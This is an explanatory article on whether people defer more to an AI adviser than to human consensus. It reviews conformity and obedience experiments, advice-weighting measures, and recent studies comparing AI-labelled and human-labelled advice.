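# Do people defer more to a single confident AI than to human consensus?

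## What counts as deferring, and how is it measured?

People settle many questions by asking friends, looking at what most others think or finding an expert. Many now ask a chatbot, which runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on text that writes answers in ordinary language. Psychologists have studied how groups and authorities change people's answers since the middle of the twentieth century, and research on advice from computers came later. Both bear on whether one AI system that sounds sure sways people more than several people who agree.

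Suppose a gardener guesses that 100 tulip bulbs will fill a new bed. A chatbot says without hedging that the bed needs 200, while three neighbours with similar beds all say about 120. The gardener buys 130. We can't tell from the purchase alone whether the gardener deferred to the chatbot, the neighbours, both or neither.

### The terms

Deference means moving one's judgment towards a source's answer because the source gave it. If the gardener measures the bed again and works out 130 from the spacing on the packet, that isn't deference, even though the source gave the same number. Conformity means changing an answer to match what a group says, as the gardener would by buying 120 instead of 100 because all three neighbours said 120. Human consensus is agreement among several people, such as the three neighbours. Experimenters show it to participants as a majority, a set of matching opinions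 or an average estimate.

A group can influence people in two ways. The gardener may follow the neighbours because they have planted beds like this one, which makes their agreement evidence about how many bulbs fit. This is informational influence. The gardener may also dread explaining to them why their advice went unused. Giving way for that reason, because disagreeing is uncomfortable or has unwelcome consequences, is normative influence. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) start from these two motives in *Conforming to AI vs. humans* and ask whether the wish to belong influences people when the opinions come from an AI.

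Stated confidence is how sure a source says it is, in a number ("90% sure") or in words ("I'm not certain"). The chatbot in the example gave neither, but its flat answer still conveys certainty. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people take a plain statement without hedges for a confident one. Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of such days. A source that is often wrong can therefore still be well calibrated, if its stated confidence is low enough to match.

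Deferring can be the right choice. If the bed holds 200 bulbs, the gardener who bought 130 deferred too little. Overreliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgment, or another source, would have done better. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. An older term, automation bias, covers both following an automated aid's error and missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a writer leaves in a misspelt name because the spellchecker didn't mark it.

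### Answer, advice, answer again

Most measurements of deference to advice come from judge-advisor experiments, in which a participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then answers again. The adviser can be a person, a group or an algorithm (*Advice taking when the stakes are high*, 2025). *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) is a typical example. Participants looked at photographs of crowds of between 15 and 5,000 people, entered a count and rated their confidence in it. Then they saw a recommended count, with a reminder of their own, and entered a second one. The most accurate fifth earned a bonus, which gave participants a reason to use good advice.

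The usual score is weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose the gardener had seen only the chatbot's figure. The first answer is 100, the advice 200 and the final answer 130, so the weight is 30/100, or 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 that they split the difference, and 1 that they adopted the advice whole. Splitting the difference is sensible when two independent guesses are equally good, but people usually move less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 37% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser was neutral, not far from the gardener's 30%. They moved 32% when the description suggested poor advice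 and 48% when it suggested good advice.

Many AI experiments ask for a choice between two options, where nobody can move 30% of the way. Researchers then count how often the final answer matches the AI's (the agreement fraction) or how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice (the switch fraction). Agreement is the weaker measure, because it includes everyone who already thought what the AI went on to say. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and set out the eight possible combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers. In a two-option question, only the four that begin with a disagreement can show whether the advice won:

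| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | the person rightly followed the AI |
| wrong | right | wrong | the person wrongly held out |
| right | wrong | wrong | the person wrongly followed the AI |
| right | wrong | right | the person rightly held out |

Studies differ in how they score people who were already wrong before seeing wrong advice, and this affects how much overreliance they report. Ten of the 22 studies use a traditional rule that counts any final answer matching wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person was already wrong. Another ten use a 2023 rule that excludes these cases because the advice changed nothing. The 2023 rule is closer to the meaning of overreliance given above.

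### One behaviour, several scores

Lee and colleagues showed each participant four opinions at once and used a different index, in which *M* is the mean of the four:

$$\frac{|\text{pre} - M| - |\text{post} - M|}{|\text{pre} - M| + |\text{post} - M|}$$

The index compares the first and final answers' distances from *M*. With the gardener's numbers and *M* at 200, the distance shrinks from 100 to 70, so the score is 30/(100 + 70), or about 0.18. The same behaviour scored 0.30 above. For any final answer between the first answer and *M*, a weight of *w* becomes *w*/(2 − *w*), so the two measures agree only at 0 and 1. Equal increases in weight also produce unequal increases in the index. A rise in weight from 0.3 to 0.4 adds about 0.07, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.15. Scores from studies that use different measures therefore can't be compared directly to tell which source moved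 people more.

Studies that report weight on advice also differ in how they treat awkward cases. The score is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the formula then divides by zero. When the two are close, the score can be extreme. For example, someone who says 100, sees 101 and ends at 105 scores 5. Researchers drop the undefined cases, which are few (0.67% of scores in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, for instance) but not random. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, the advice was the correct answer, so the 2% of trials that the researchers removed for this reason were those in which the participant's first answer was right.

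Researchers commonly move scores outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer limit. A gardener who distrusts chatbots and lowers an estimate from 100 to 70 on seeing "200" has a weight of −0.30, which becomes 0, as if the advice had had no effect. Bogert and colleagues print the formula with absolute values in the numerator and denominator, which would turn the same score into +0.30. (Their rule for excluding scores below −1 suggests that they kept the sign in practice.) Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, had a good reason to let scores run as high as 5. Their participants answered on a sliding scale from "definitely" one label to "definitely" the other, so overshooting the advice meant ending up surer than the adviser, which is a real response rather than a measurement error.

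An average can also hide how people use advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) explains that a mean weight of 0.3 may come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%, without ever compromising. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore measure whether people change their answers separately from how far they change them.

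The averaging method can even change which adviser appears to have more influence. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants make forecasts, such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, with advice labelled as coming from an organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Fitting one weight to all the rounds together gave 0.65 for the organisation's AI and 0.55 for the human expert. Using the same data, but taking each participant's average weight on advice and then averaging across participants, gave 0.38 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. The results differ because fitting all rounds together gives far more influence to rounds in which the advice was a long way from the participant's first answer. If someone ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 60 units towards advice that is 100 away,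 the simple average of the two weights is 0.30 and the fitted weight is 0.59. Neither difference between the AI and the expert was statistically reliable, and each source came with its own set of tasks in a fixed order, so the experiment can't show which label has more influence. It does show that a small gap between AI and human advice is doubtful until a second averaging method confirms it.

### What no score shows

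All of these numbers describe people's answers, not their private beliefs. A participant may move towards the advice to earn the bonus or to please the experimenter, and another may start to doubt their first answer but keep it out of pride. Some experiments address part of this problem by measuring confidence twice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made a yes/no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after seeing AI advice, so the ratings would show a drop from 6 to 3 even if someone kept the same answer. Asking people how much they trust the adviser is less helpful because, as Love and colleagues report, stated trust has not matched actual use of advice in several studies.

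A change of answer also doesn't show why the person changed it, and the usual experimental design may bias the comparison between AI and human groups. Most judge-advisor experiments run on a computer, with advisers whom the participant never meets. This preserves the informational influence of human consensus but removes most of its normative influence. The gardener has a reason to care what the neighbours think, since they will walk past the bed in April, but has no such reason to care about "the average of other participants". A finding that AI advice outweighs the advice of an anonymous crowd might therefore not carry over to colleagues in a meeting. Lee and colleagues say their own experiment cannot separate conformity from advice taking or from trust in the source.

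The score is also hard to apply to chatbots, because it requires a first answer and people often open a chatbot before they have one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the judge-advisor design suits chatbot use poorly because influence builds up over many turns, a user may accept half of a reply and reject the rest, and the chatbot's framing of a problem can shape what the user asks next. Still, in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before seeing the advice so that any change could be measured.

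### Three comparisons that the question runs together

"Deferring more to AI" can mean deferring more to AI than to people when both give the same advice, deferring more to AI than to people when their advice differs, or deferring more with AI advice than with none.

Some experiments give participants identical advice and change only the named source. Bogert and colleagues credited the same count either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to "the average guess of 5000 other people". Since nothing else differs, any difference in the weight participants give the advice comes from what they believe about the source. Researchers call it algorithm appreciation when people give the advice more weight under the algorithm's name, and algorithm aversion when they give it less. The human source varies between studies. Vodrahalli and colleagues marked the advice with a small icon of a person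 or a computer and described both sources as 80% accurate. Lee and colleagues credited four opinions to four AI brands or to four named people, which compares a group with a group. Of these designs, that of Bogert and colleagues comes closest to comparing one AI with a human consensus, but participants saw only a number, so the algorithm's advice had no confident tone. If an experiment gave only the AI a confident tone, it would be unclear whether the tone or the source caused any difference in weight.

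In the gardener's case the AI and the people disagree, and both answers are in view. This is the most direct test of whom people follow, and it is harder to score. Let *a* be the weight on the chatbot and *b* the weight on the neighbours, with the rest staying on the first answer:

$$130 = 100 + a(200 - 100) + b(120 - 100)$$

Both weights cannot be determined from a single purchase. The gardener would have bought 130 bulbs with a weight of 0.30 on the chatbot and nothing on the neighbours, or with 0.125 on the chatbot and 0.875 on the neighbours. Liu and Sinchaisri fitted weights of this kind to rounds that showed two AI sources side by side, and they note that the method works only if the distances between each piece of advice and the first answer vary independently. A choice between two options avoids this problem because the person must side with one source or the other. But the experimenter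 must record the participant's initial opinion, because siding with an AI that shares one's opinion doesn't show deference.

The last comparison is between people who receive AI advice and people who receive none. Researchers can use it to test whether the advice changes answers and whether it makes them better or worse, which they need to know to study overreliance. Because no human adviser takes part, the comparison cannot show whether AI advice moves people more than human advice does. If gardeners move 40% of the way from their own guess to a chatbot's figure, they might have moved 20% or 60% of the way to their neighbours' figure.

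## How far do people follow a human majority or a human authority?

Two lines of research measure how far people move towards other people's answers, and their findings seem at first to conflict. In conformity experiments, people give up plainly correct answers because a group gives a wrong one, whereas in advice experiments, people stick to their own answers even when other people's would improve them.

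### One person against a unanimous group

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1955) describes seating a male college student among six to eight others and having everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All the others worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they agreed on a wrong line. The student answered after hearing almost everyone else. Asch's 123 participants accepted the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, whereas people who match the lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time.

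That figure is a share of answers, not of people. About a quarter of the participants never gave in, while some went with the group on nearly every round. In interviews afterwards, some who yielded said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, which is informational influence. Others said they wanted to hide what they took for a defect in themselves, which is closer to normative influence. Many suspected the others were copying the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway.

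Asch also varied the number of opponents:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

In Asch's experiments, one person contradicting what participants could see for themselves had almost no effect on their answers, while three people had nearly the full effect. Asch concluded that the size of the majority matters only up to a point. Later researchers have disputed exactly how conformity changes as the majority grows.

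The majority's unanimity mattered more than its size. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. To test whether this was because the partner was right, Asch also tried dissenters who were wrong. A dissenter who chose a line even further off than the majority's still cut errors to 9%. But when a partner who had been answering correctly joined the majority after six rounds, errors rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. They rose less if the partner left for an appointment with the dean.

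Asch's participants were young American men in the early 1950s, so his results might be specific to that time and place. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments that used the line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people are more willing to put a group's goals before their own. Conformity had not disappeared, though, and the average error rate was 25% across 44 close replications from that analysis, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023).

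Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment in 2021 with 210 people at the University of Bern, each facing five confederates. Without payment for accuracy, participants gave wrong answers on 33% of the rounds in which the group was wrong, close to Asch's figure. A second set of participants earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. A franc is a small sum, and the effect of a larger one was not tested.

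Paying people for accuracy can weaken or strengthen conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman in which 90 people identified figures they had seen, alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. A chance to win $20 for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if people conform both to avoid awkwardness and because they treat the group's answer as evidence. Money gives people a reason to put up with some awkwardness, but it also gives those who can't tell what the answer is more reason to rely on the group. The sample was small, but in an online trivia experiment with 391 participants, payment also made people side with the most popular answer more often.

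The Bern participants then answered five yes/no political questions after hearing the confederates agree on an answer. 72% of participants said trade unions should have more power when the group said so, compared with 29% when the group opposed it. Across the five questions the average gap was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader report as a conformity rate of 38%. This is the share of answers that followed the group, assuming that some people say whatever the group says and the rest give their own view. It doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, since nobody recorded their views beforehand. Participants also answered in front of the group, so some may have kept a different opinion to themselves.

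### Obeying an order and trusting an expert

The classic experiments on authority measured obedience. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Stanley Milgram told 40 men that they were helping with research on punishment and learning. An experimenter instructed each man to give a "learner" in another room a stronger electric shock after every mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. If the man hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts.

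Obedience fell sharply in several later versions of Milgram's experiment. Only about a fifth of participants went to the end when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone. Only 4 of 40 did when two fellow "teachers" refused to continue, and none of 20 did when two experimenters gave contradictory instructions. Open disagreement thus weakened the experimenter's authority, much as it weakened the majority's influence in Asch's experiments.

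Jerry Burger, in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), repeated Milgram's procedure but stopped it at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Of his 40 participants, 28 (70%) were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's most similar version, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts had gone to the end, so Burger plausibly inferred that most of his would have too, though he could not observe this.

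Researchers still dispute what these experiments show. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) re-examined Milgram's records and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so some of the obedience may have come from people who had realised the shocks were fake. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants were cooperating with a scientific project they thought worthwhile rather than obeying orders. Burger's study offers some support for this, since nobody carried on after the fourth prompt, the one most plainly worded as an order. But that evidence is weaker than it looks, because only people who had already resisted three prompts heard the fourth.

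An order gives someone a reason to act even if they disagree with it, while an expert's statement gives them a reason to believe it. A trainee gardener who is ordered to plant 200 bulbs but thinks 130 would do may plant only 130 once the head gardener has gone home. A trainee who accepts that the bed holds 200 doesn't need supervision. Milgram's procedure combined orders with expert claims. Obedience dropped when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, which suggests that supervision mattered, but he also assured participants that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, the kind of claim people accept from an expert. Obedience rates therefore don't measure how far people trust expertise, which is the closer comparison for a chatbot, since a chatbot normally has no power to punish a user who ignores it.

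An order from an authority can even make a majority less persuasive. *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants played an executive deciding on a purchase after all their colleagues had chosen option A. Participants were more likely to choose option B if the colleagues had chosen A on their boss's orders. Colleagues who are following orders provide little evidence about which option is better.

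Advice experiments come closer to measuring trust in an adviser's knowledge. Bailey and colleagues found an 11-point gap between advisers described as good and those described neutrally, but expertise alone does not account for it, because the "good" category included averages of several earlier participants as well as experts. The gap may also be too large. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished reduces it to 5 points (41% for good advisers and 36% for neutral ones), although another test found no clear sign of missing studies in either category.

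### Too little weight on advice

Even when advisers are described as good, people move only 48% of the way towards their advice. An equally good adviser should get slightly more weight than that, and an expert should often get more than half. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) call this tendency to give advice less weight than one's own opinion egocentric discounting. They also found that advisers gain a reputation quickly and that a good reputation can be easier to lose than to earn.

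One explanation for this discounting is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. Another is caution, since an adviser may be careless or have something to gain. Mercier and Morin think some discounting is sensible for that reason. But these explanations don't fully account for it. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen, then saw the judgment and confidence of a computer adviser with no motive to mislead. In one of the two experiments, participants were also told how accurate and well calibrated they and the adviser were. They still gave their own judgments too much weight, which hurt their performance most when the adviser was good.

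When several people agree, the gap between what advice deserves and what it gets should widen. If a person and *n* advisers are all equally accurate and make independent errors, the best estimate is the plain average of all the answers. The person's own answer then deserves a weight of 1/(*n* + 1), and the advisers' average deserves the rest:

$$\text{weight on the group's average} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

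The gardener who guessed 100 bulbs while three neighbours averaged 120 should give the neighbours' average a weight of 3/4 and buy 115. With eight neighbours, the weight should be 8/9. People adjust far less than this. In the four studies in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009), participants relied more on groups than on individuals, but the size of the group made only a modest difference. When asked, they rated larger groups as more accurate, yet most still underweighted the group's judgment when they revised their own. In a working paper by Yaniv, participants who received two to eight opinions gave weight to those near their own and ignored distant ones. Their accuracy improved substantially, but less than it could have.

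The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet calculated how often a majority is right on questions with two possible answers. If each person is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. Mercier and Morin report that people consistently underestimate how often majorities are right. They also describe games in which each player privately draws one coloured ball from an urn, sees the guesses of earlier players, and then guesses which colour is more common. If the two previous players made the same guess, that should normally outweigh a player's own ball, but players often trust their own ball instead.

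Real crowds are useful even though their members are less independent than Condorcet assumed. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. On a typical question, the crowd's answer was better than about 65% of individual answers. Over a whole topic, the crowd did better than about 85% of individuals, because it was consistent while even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

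### Why both findings can be true

Asch's participants adopted the group's answer 36.8% of the time, and people in advice experiments move 37% of the way towards a neutrally described adviser. These figures measure different things and their closeness is a coincidence, but they suggest that people appear to follow others too much in Asch's experiment and too little in advice experiments largely because the two are judged by different standards. In Asch's line task, participants could see the right answer, so any movement towards the group was a mistake. In an estimation task with an equally good adviser, moving less than halfway wastes information.

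How much people conform also depends on whether they answer publicly or privately. Mercier and Morin report that participants who answer Asch's line task privately almost entirely neglect the group's opinion. On harder perceptual tasks, the group has a strong influence even in private. So most of the conformity in Asch's experiment was probably normative, while private conformity on hard questions is mostly informational. In one study covered by Capuano and Chekroun (2024), *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 71 students did Asch's task either face to face or through a computer. The group swayed them in both conditions, but more face to face. Public conformity can also reflect a change in private opinion. In another study from the review, 170 students discussing torture online conformed more in public than in private, but the majority still influenced the opinions they gave afterwards.

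People's response to a majority also depends on how it is presented. Mercier and Morin found that people generally respond sensibly to the size of a majority when they can see the individual opinions, but not when they read that "75% of people" chose something. Opinion polls sometimes draw people towards the majority and sometimes towards the minority, and telling people how many scientists agree changes their views in some studies but not in others. Mercier and Morin suggest that this is because humans evolved to judge agreement by watching others, and percentages are a recent invention. They proposed this explanation to account for existing results, and it still needs direct tests.

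An average gives even less information than a percentage. An average of 120 bulbs could come from three neighbours who all said 120, or from neighbours who said 20, 100 and 240. People move further towards advice when advisers agree closely, but an average doesn't show whether they do. *How wise is the crowd?* (2025) points out that most advice studies show participants only a single estimate or an average, with nothing about how the opinions were spread.

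A crowd's answer can influence people even when it is only a number on a screen. Simoiu and colleagues showed some participants the crowd's answer so far before they gave their own, and the crowd became less accurate, apparently because people followed one another. The timing may explain why the number had more influence there than in most advice experiments, which ask for participants' own answers first. Yaniv (2012) argues that people give others' opinions too little weight when they already hold one of their own. Asking first probably lowers the weight people give an AI's advice as well, so it affects the overall level of deference more than the comparison between AI and people.

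How an experiment presents the humans affects the comparison, and most comparisons with AI show them only as a number on a screen. Participants in Bogert and colleagues' study saw a crowd average, so they couldn't see people agreeing and had no one to disappoint. Lee and colleagues' four named people were closer to Asch's group. An anonymous average is one of the weakest forms of human consensus, which limits what a study shows when the AI has more influence than the average. Where the average has more influence, people in the room would probably outweigh the AI by even more.

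## Does the same advice move people more when it comes from an AI than from other people?

An average shown on a screen is a weak form of human consensus, but it lets experimenters attribute the same number to an AI or to people. Bogert (2021) notes in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* that most earlier research compared algorithmic advice only with participants' own judgment, which people tend to overrate. The human label matters because someone who ignores an algorithm may distrust algorithms, or may prefer their own answer to anyone else's.

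### How much the label adds

Bogert and colleagues ran three experiments with about 1,500 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person estimated the number of people in ten photographs, five easy and five hard. In the first experiment, one group was told that all its advice came from an algorithm, and the other that all its advice came from a crowd. The advice was always the correct count. Weight on advice was 0.108 higher in the algorithm group.

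In the second experiment, everyone saw each label on five photographs, and the difference was 0.069. In the third, where half of the advice was wrong, it was 0.059. For a gardener who first guessed 100 bulbs and then saw advice of 200, effects of this size would mean buying 6 to 11 more bulbs because the advice came from an algorithm. The third estimate is the least certain, since its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from nearly zero to 0.118.

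People who see the label change from one photograph to the next can guess what the researchers are comparing, and may give the answers they think the researchers want. If they had done this in the second experiment, where they saw both labels, the effect should have been larger. It was smaller, which is some evidence against this explanation.

In all three experiments, the label mattered more on hard photographs, by about 0.04. In the second, it had no reliable effect on easy photographs (0.027), so the overall difference came from the hard ones. But people also gave more weight to advice from either source when the photograph was hard. In the first experiment, difficulty raised that weight by 0.150, more than labeling the advice as an algorithm's did. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had found no effect of difficulty on the preference for algorithms, or the opposite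 effect, but argue that their own experiments varied difficulty more strongly and precisely.

These results date from April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. "An algorithm trained on 5000 images" sounds like a specialised counting tool, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may expect something different from an AI. Lee and colleagues ran a more recent test with 354 adults in South Korea between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants estimated quantities, such as the length of someone's stride or the number of blue shapes in an image, and judged matters of interpretation, such as whether an artwork seemed slow-paced or fast-paced. They then saw four closely matching opinions, labelled with either the names and logos of well-known AI services or common Korean names.

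People conformed more to the AI services, by 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average), which is a small effect by the usual conventions. On the researchers' own index, the difference was 0.05. That corresponds to a rise in weight on advice of roughly 0.07 for someone with a weight of 0.3, and roughly 0.05 for someone with a weight of 0.6. The effect is close to the smaller two that Bogert and colleagues found, although the country, tasks and kind of AI were different.

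Lee and colleagues expected AI to have a larger advantage on measurable questions than on matters of interpretation. They estimated the advantage at 0.21 standard deviations on measurable questions and about half that on matters of interpretation. The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the AI label works equally well on both. When they looked at each kind of task separately, they found a clear preference for AI only on the shape-counting tasks.

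Participants also rated the credibility of each opinion before giving their second answer, which made them think about its source when it could still influence them. People who only glance at a suggestion might be less influenced by who it came from.

### A better guess, or a harder one to contradict?

The simplest explanation for the label effect is that people think the algorithm is more accurate, which isn't an unreasonable belief when the task is counting crowds. Averaging 5,000 guesses cancels out errors when some guesses are too high and others too low. But if nearly everyone underestimates a dense crowd, the average will also be too low, while a program trained on carefully counted photographs could avoid the mistake. Participants had no way of knowing that Bogert and colleagues had made the advice equally accurate under both labels, so giving the algorithm more weight was not necessarily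 a bias.

How people handled wrong advice fits this explanation. In the third experiment, half of the recommended counts were twice the true number. People gave wrong advice less weight than correct advice, by 11 points when it came from the crowd and by more than 14 points when it came from the algorithm. A person who expects an algorithm to be accurate has more reason to discount its advice when the answer looks absurd.

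By Bogert and colleagues' estimates, wrong advice still moved people more when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to a crowd. They describe people as disregarding wrong advice more strongly when it came from an algorithm, but that extra penalty (0.035) was smaller than the algorithm's advantage (0.059).

People may also think an AI is more confident than a person. In Colombatto and Fleming (2026), *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants watched an agent decide which of two grainy images contained a striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed. The agent was supposedly a person in some rounds and a machine in others, but its accuracy and response times followed the same pattern in both. Participants consistently rated the machine as more confident.

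The illusion appeared whether the researchers called the machine a robot or a computer algorithm. It also appeared in a general knowledge quiz, but was weaker in an emotion recognition task. In another experiment, Colombatto and Fleming manipulated what participants believed about the agents' abilities and found that these beliefs drove the illusion. This complicates the experiments with bare numbers, because people who think algorithms are good at counting may assume an algorithm is confident in its count even when it gives only a number.

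Belief in the AI's accuracy is a less convincing explanation when people can see that its answer is wrong. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) gave 1,445 online workers simple images to classify, along with AI recommendations that were sometimes plainly mistaken. The workers could do the task perfectly without help, yet a substantial share followed the mistakes. Liel and Zalmanson's 2023 report, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, covers three studies in which 1,085 workers followed the wrong recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, more often than when identical recommendations came from humans. In the first account of this research, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020), workers were told that the human recommendations came from a crowd.

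The top of that range is below the 36.8% in Asch's line experiments, but Asch's participants had to contradict other people face to face. People give in to the group less often when they do Asch's task in private. Liel and Zalmanson's workers had no audience either, and some still gave up an answer they could see was right.

Liel and Zalmanson suggest that this was partly normative influence. In their view, algorithms have a recognised standing in workplaces and in society, so people feel uncomfortable contradicting one, much as they do contradicting a group. Workers' reported discomfort at disagreeing with the AI statistically accounted for some, but not all, of their tendency to follow its wrong recommendations.

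Discomfort is an ambiguous measure, though. Someone who sees a cat that the system has labeled "dog" may feel uneasy about defying the system, or may wonder what they have missed. The second feeling is closer to informational influence, even if both people give the same answer on a questionnaire. Workers may also be deferring to their employer rather than to the AI. On Mechanical Turk, whoever posts a job can refuse to pay for work they consider poor, so a worker might follow the recommendation because it seems to show what the employer wants.

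Workers followed fewer wrong recommendations when they thought their decisions had serious real-life consequences. Many of them could therefore resist when they had a reason to, but it's still unclear why they gave in at other times. Serious consequences can outweigh social discomfort, but they can also make people look properly at images they would otherwise have clicked past. Either explanation could also account for the experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which a $20 prize halved conformity on easy tasks.

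Lee and colleagues examined a different social motive, the wish to belong. They asked participants how often others ignored or excluded them, and expected this to matter more for conformity to people than to AI, because only people can offer acceptance. Instead, participants who felt more excluded conformed less to the AI services, while exclusion had no clear relation to conformity to people. Loneliness showed the same pattern.

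This makes it unlikely that people followed the AI services in order to feel accepted, since those with the greatest need for acceptance followed them least. It doesn't rule out Liel and Zalmanson's explanation, because people may find it awkward to overrule an AI even if they don't want its acceptance. It also doesn't show that being excluded makes people resist AI, because Lee and colleagues measured exclusion instead of creating it, and excluded people may differ from others in many ways. Excluded people weren't more responsive to the human names, so advice under those names may have involved too little human contact to bring out a desire for acceptance.

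### It depends which humans

An AI can look influential simply because it is compared with an unimpressive human adviser. *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024; revised and extended in 2026) compared GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with one anonymous student. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by GPT-2, an older AI model, and some begun by a person and finished by GPT-2. They estimated what percentage of each article a human had written. Then they saw either GPT-4's estimate or the first estimate of a randomly chosen student in the same session, and answered again.

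The average weight was 0.592 on ChatGPT's advice and 0.326 on the student's. That gap of 0.27 is more than twice the largest one that Bogert and colleagues found, probably partly because one unknown student is a much less impressive source than 5,000 people. The task may also have favoured ChatGPT, since an AI might seem especially qualified to recognise AI writing.

This study did not isolate the effect of the label, because the two groups also saw different estimates. Each participant who got AI advice saw one of 24 estimates GPT-4 had produced for that article, and the others saw the chosen student's estimate. On average the two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate, scoring 72.1% and 71.9%, so accuracy can hardly explain such a large gap in how much weight people gave the advice. But the estimates could have differed in other ways, such as how far they tended to be from participants'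 own answers. Fu and Hanaki found that a larger distance made people more likely to use the advice at all, but less likely to adopt it completely.

All that extra deference did little for accuracy. Final answers scored 73.4% with ChatGPT's help and 72.7% with a student's.

In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions. They repeated the ChatGPT condition, replaced classmates with students from the earlier sessions, and added advice from academic linguists:

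| Source of advice | Average weight, 2023–24 | Average weight, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.592 | 0.505 |
| One student | 0.326 | 0.322 |
| One linguist | not tested | 0.551 |

People gave students' advice about the same weight whether the adviser was sitting in the same laboratory or had taken part months before. ChatGPT's score from 2023–24 is higher than the linguists', but its 2025 score is lower. The 2025 comparison is better because both groups followed the same procedure, and Fu and Hanaki conclude from it that people rely most on experts.

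They think ChatGPT's score may have fallen because beliefs about AI detection changed over time. Another possible explanation is that the 2025 participants were asked whether AI or humans would do better before they started the task, while the earlier participants were asked afterwards. Thinking about that question first could have changed how they used the advice. A difference of 0.05 between groups of 42 and 44 students is also too small to show that either AI or experts consistently have more influence.

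The linguists' estimates were on average less accurate than the students', at 69.2%, perhaps because the linguists were not paid for accuracy. But participants knew only that the advice came from specialists, and they gave it much more weight than a fellow student's. A relevant title can therefore add as much weight to a person's advice as the name ChatGPT adds to an AI's. The preference for AI over a random student seems to be more a preference for anyone who appears qualified than a special attraction to machines.

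*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found something similar for financial advice that an AI had written. People rated its overall quality about half a standard deviation higher when it had an expert label than when it had none. That experiment measured opinions of the advice, and people don't always act on their opinions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding what to give. Participants considered the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but donations were no different whether people had talked to a chatbot, talked to a person or received no advice, so neither kind of adviser seems to have had much influence.

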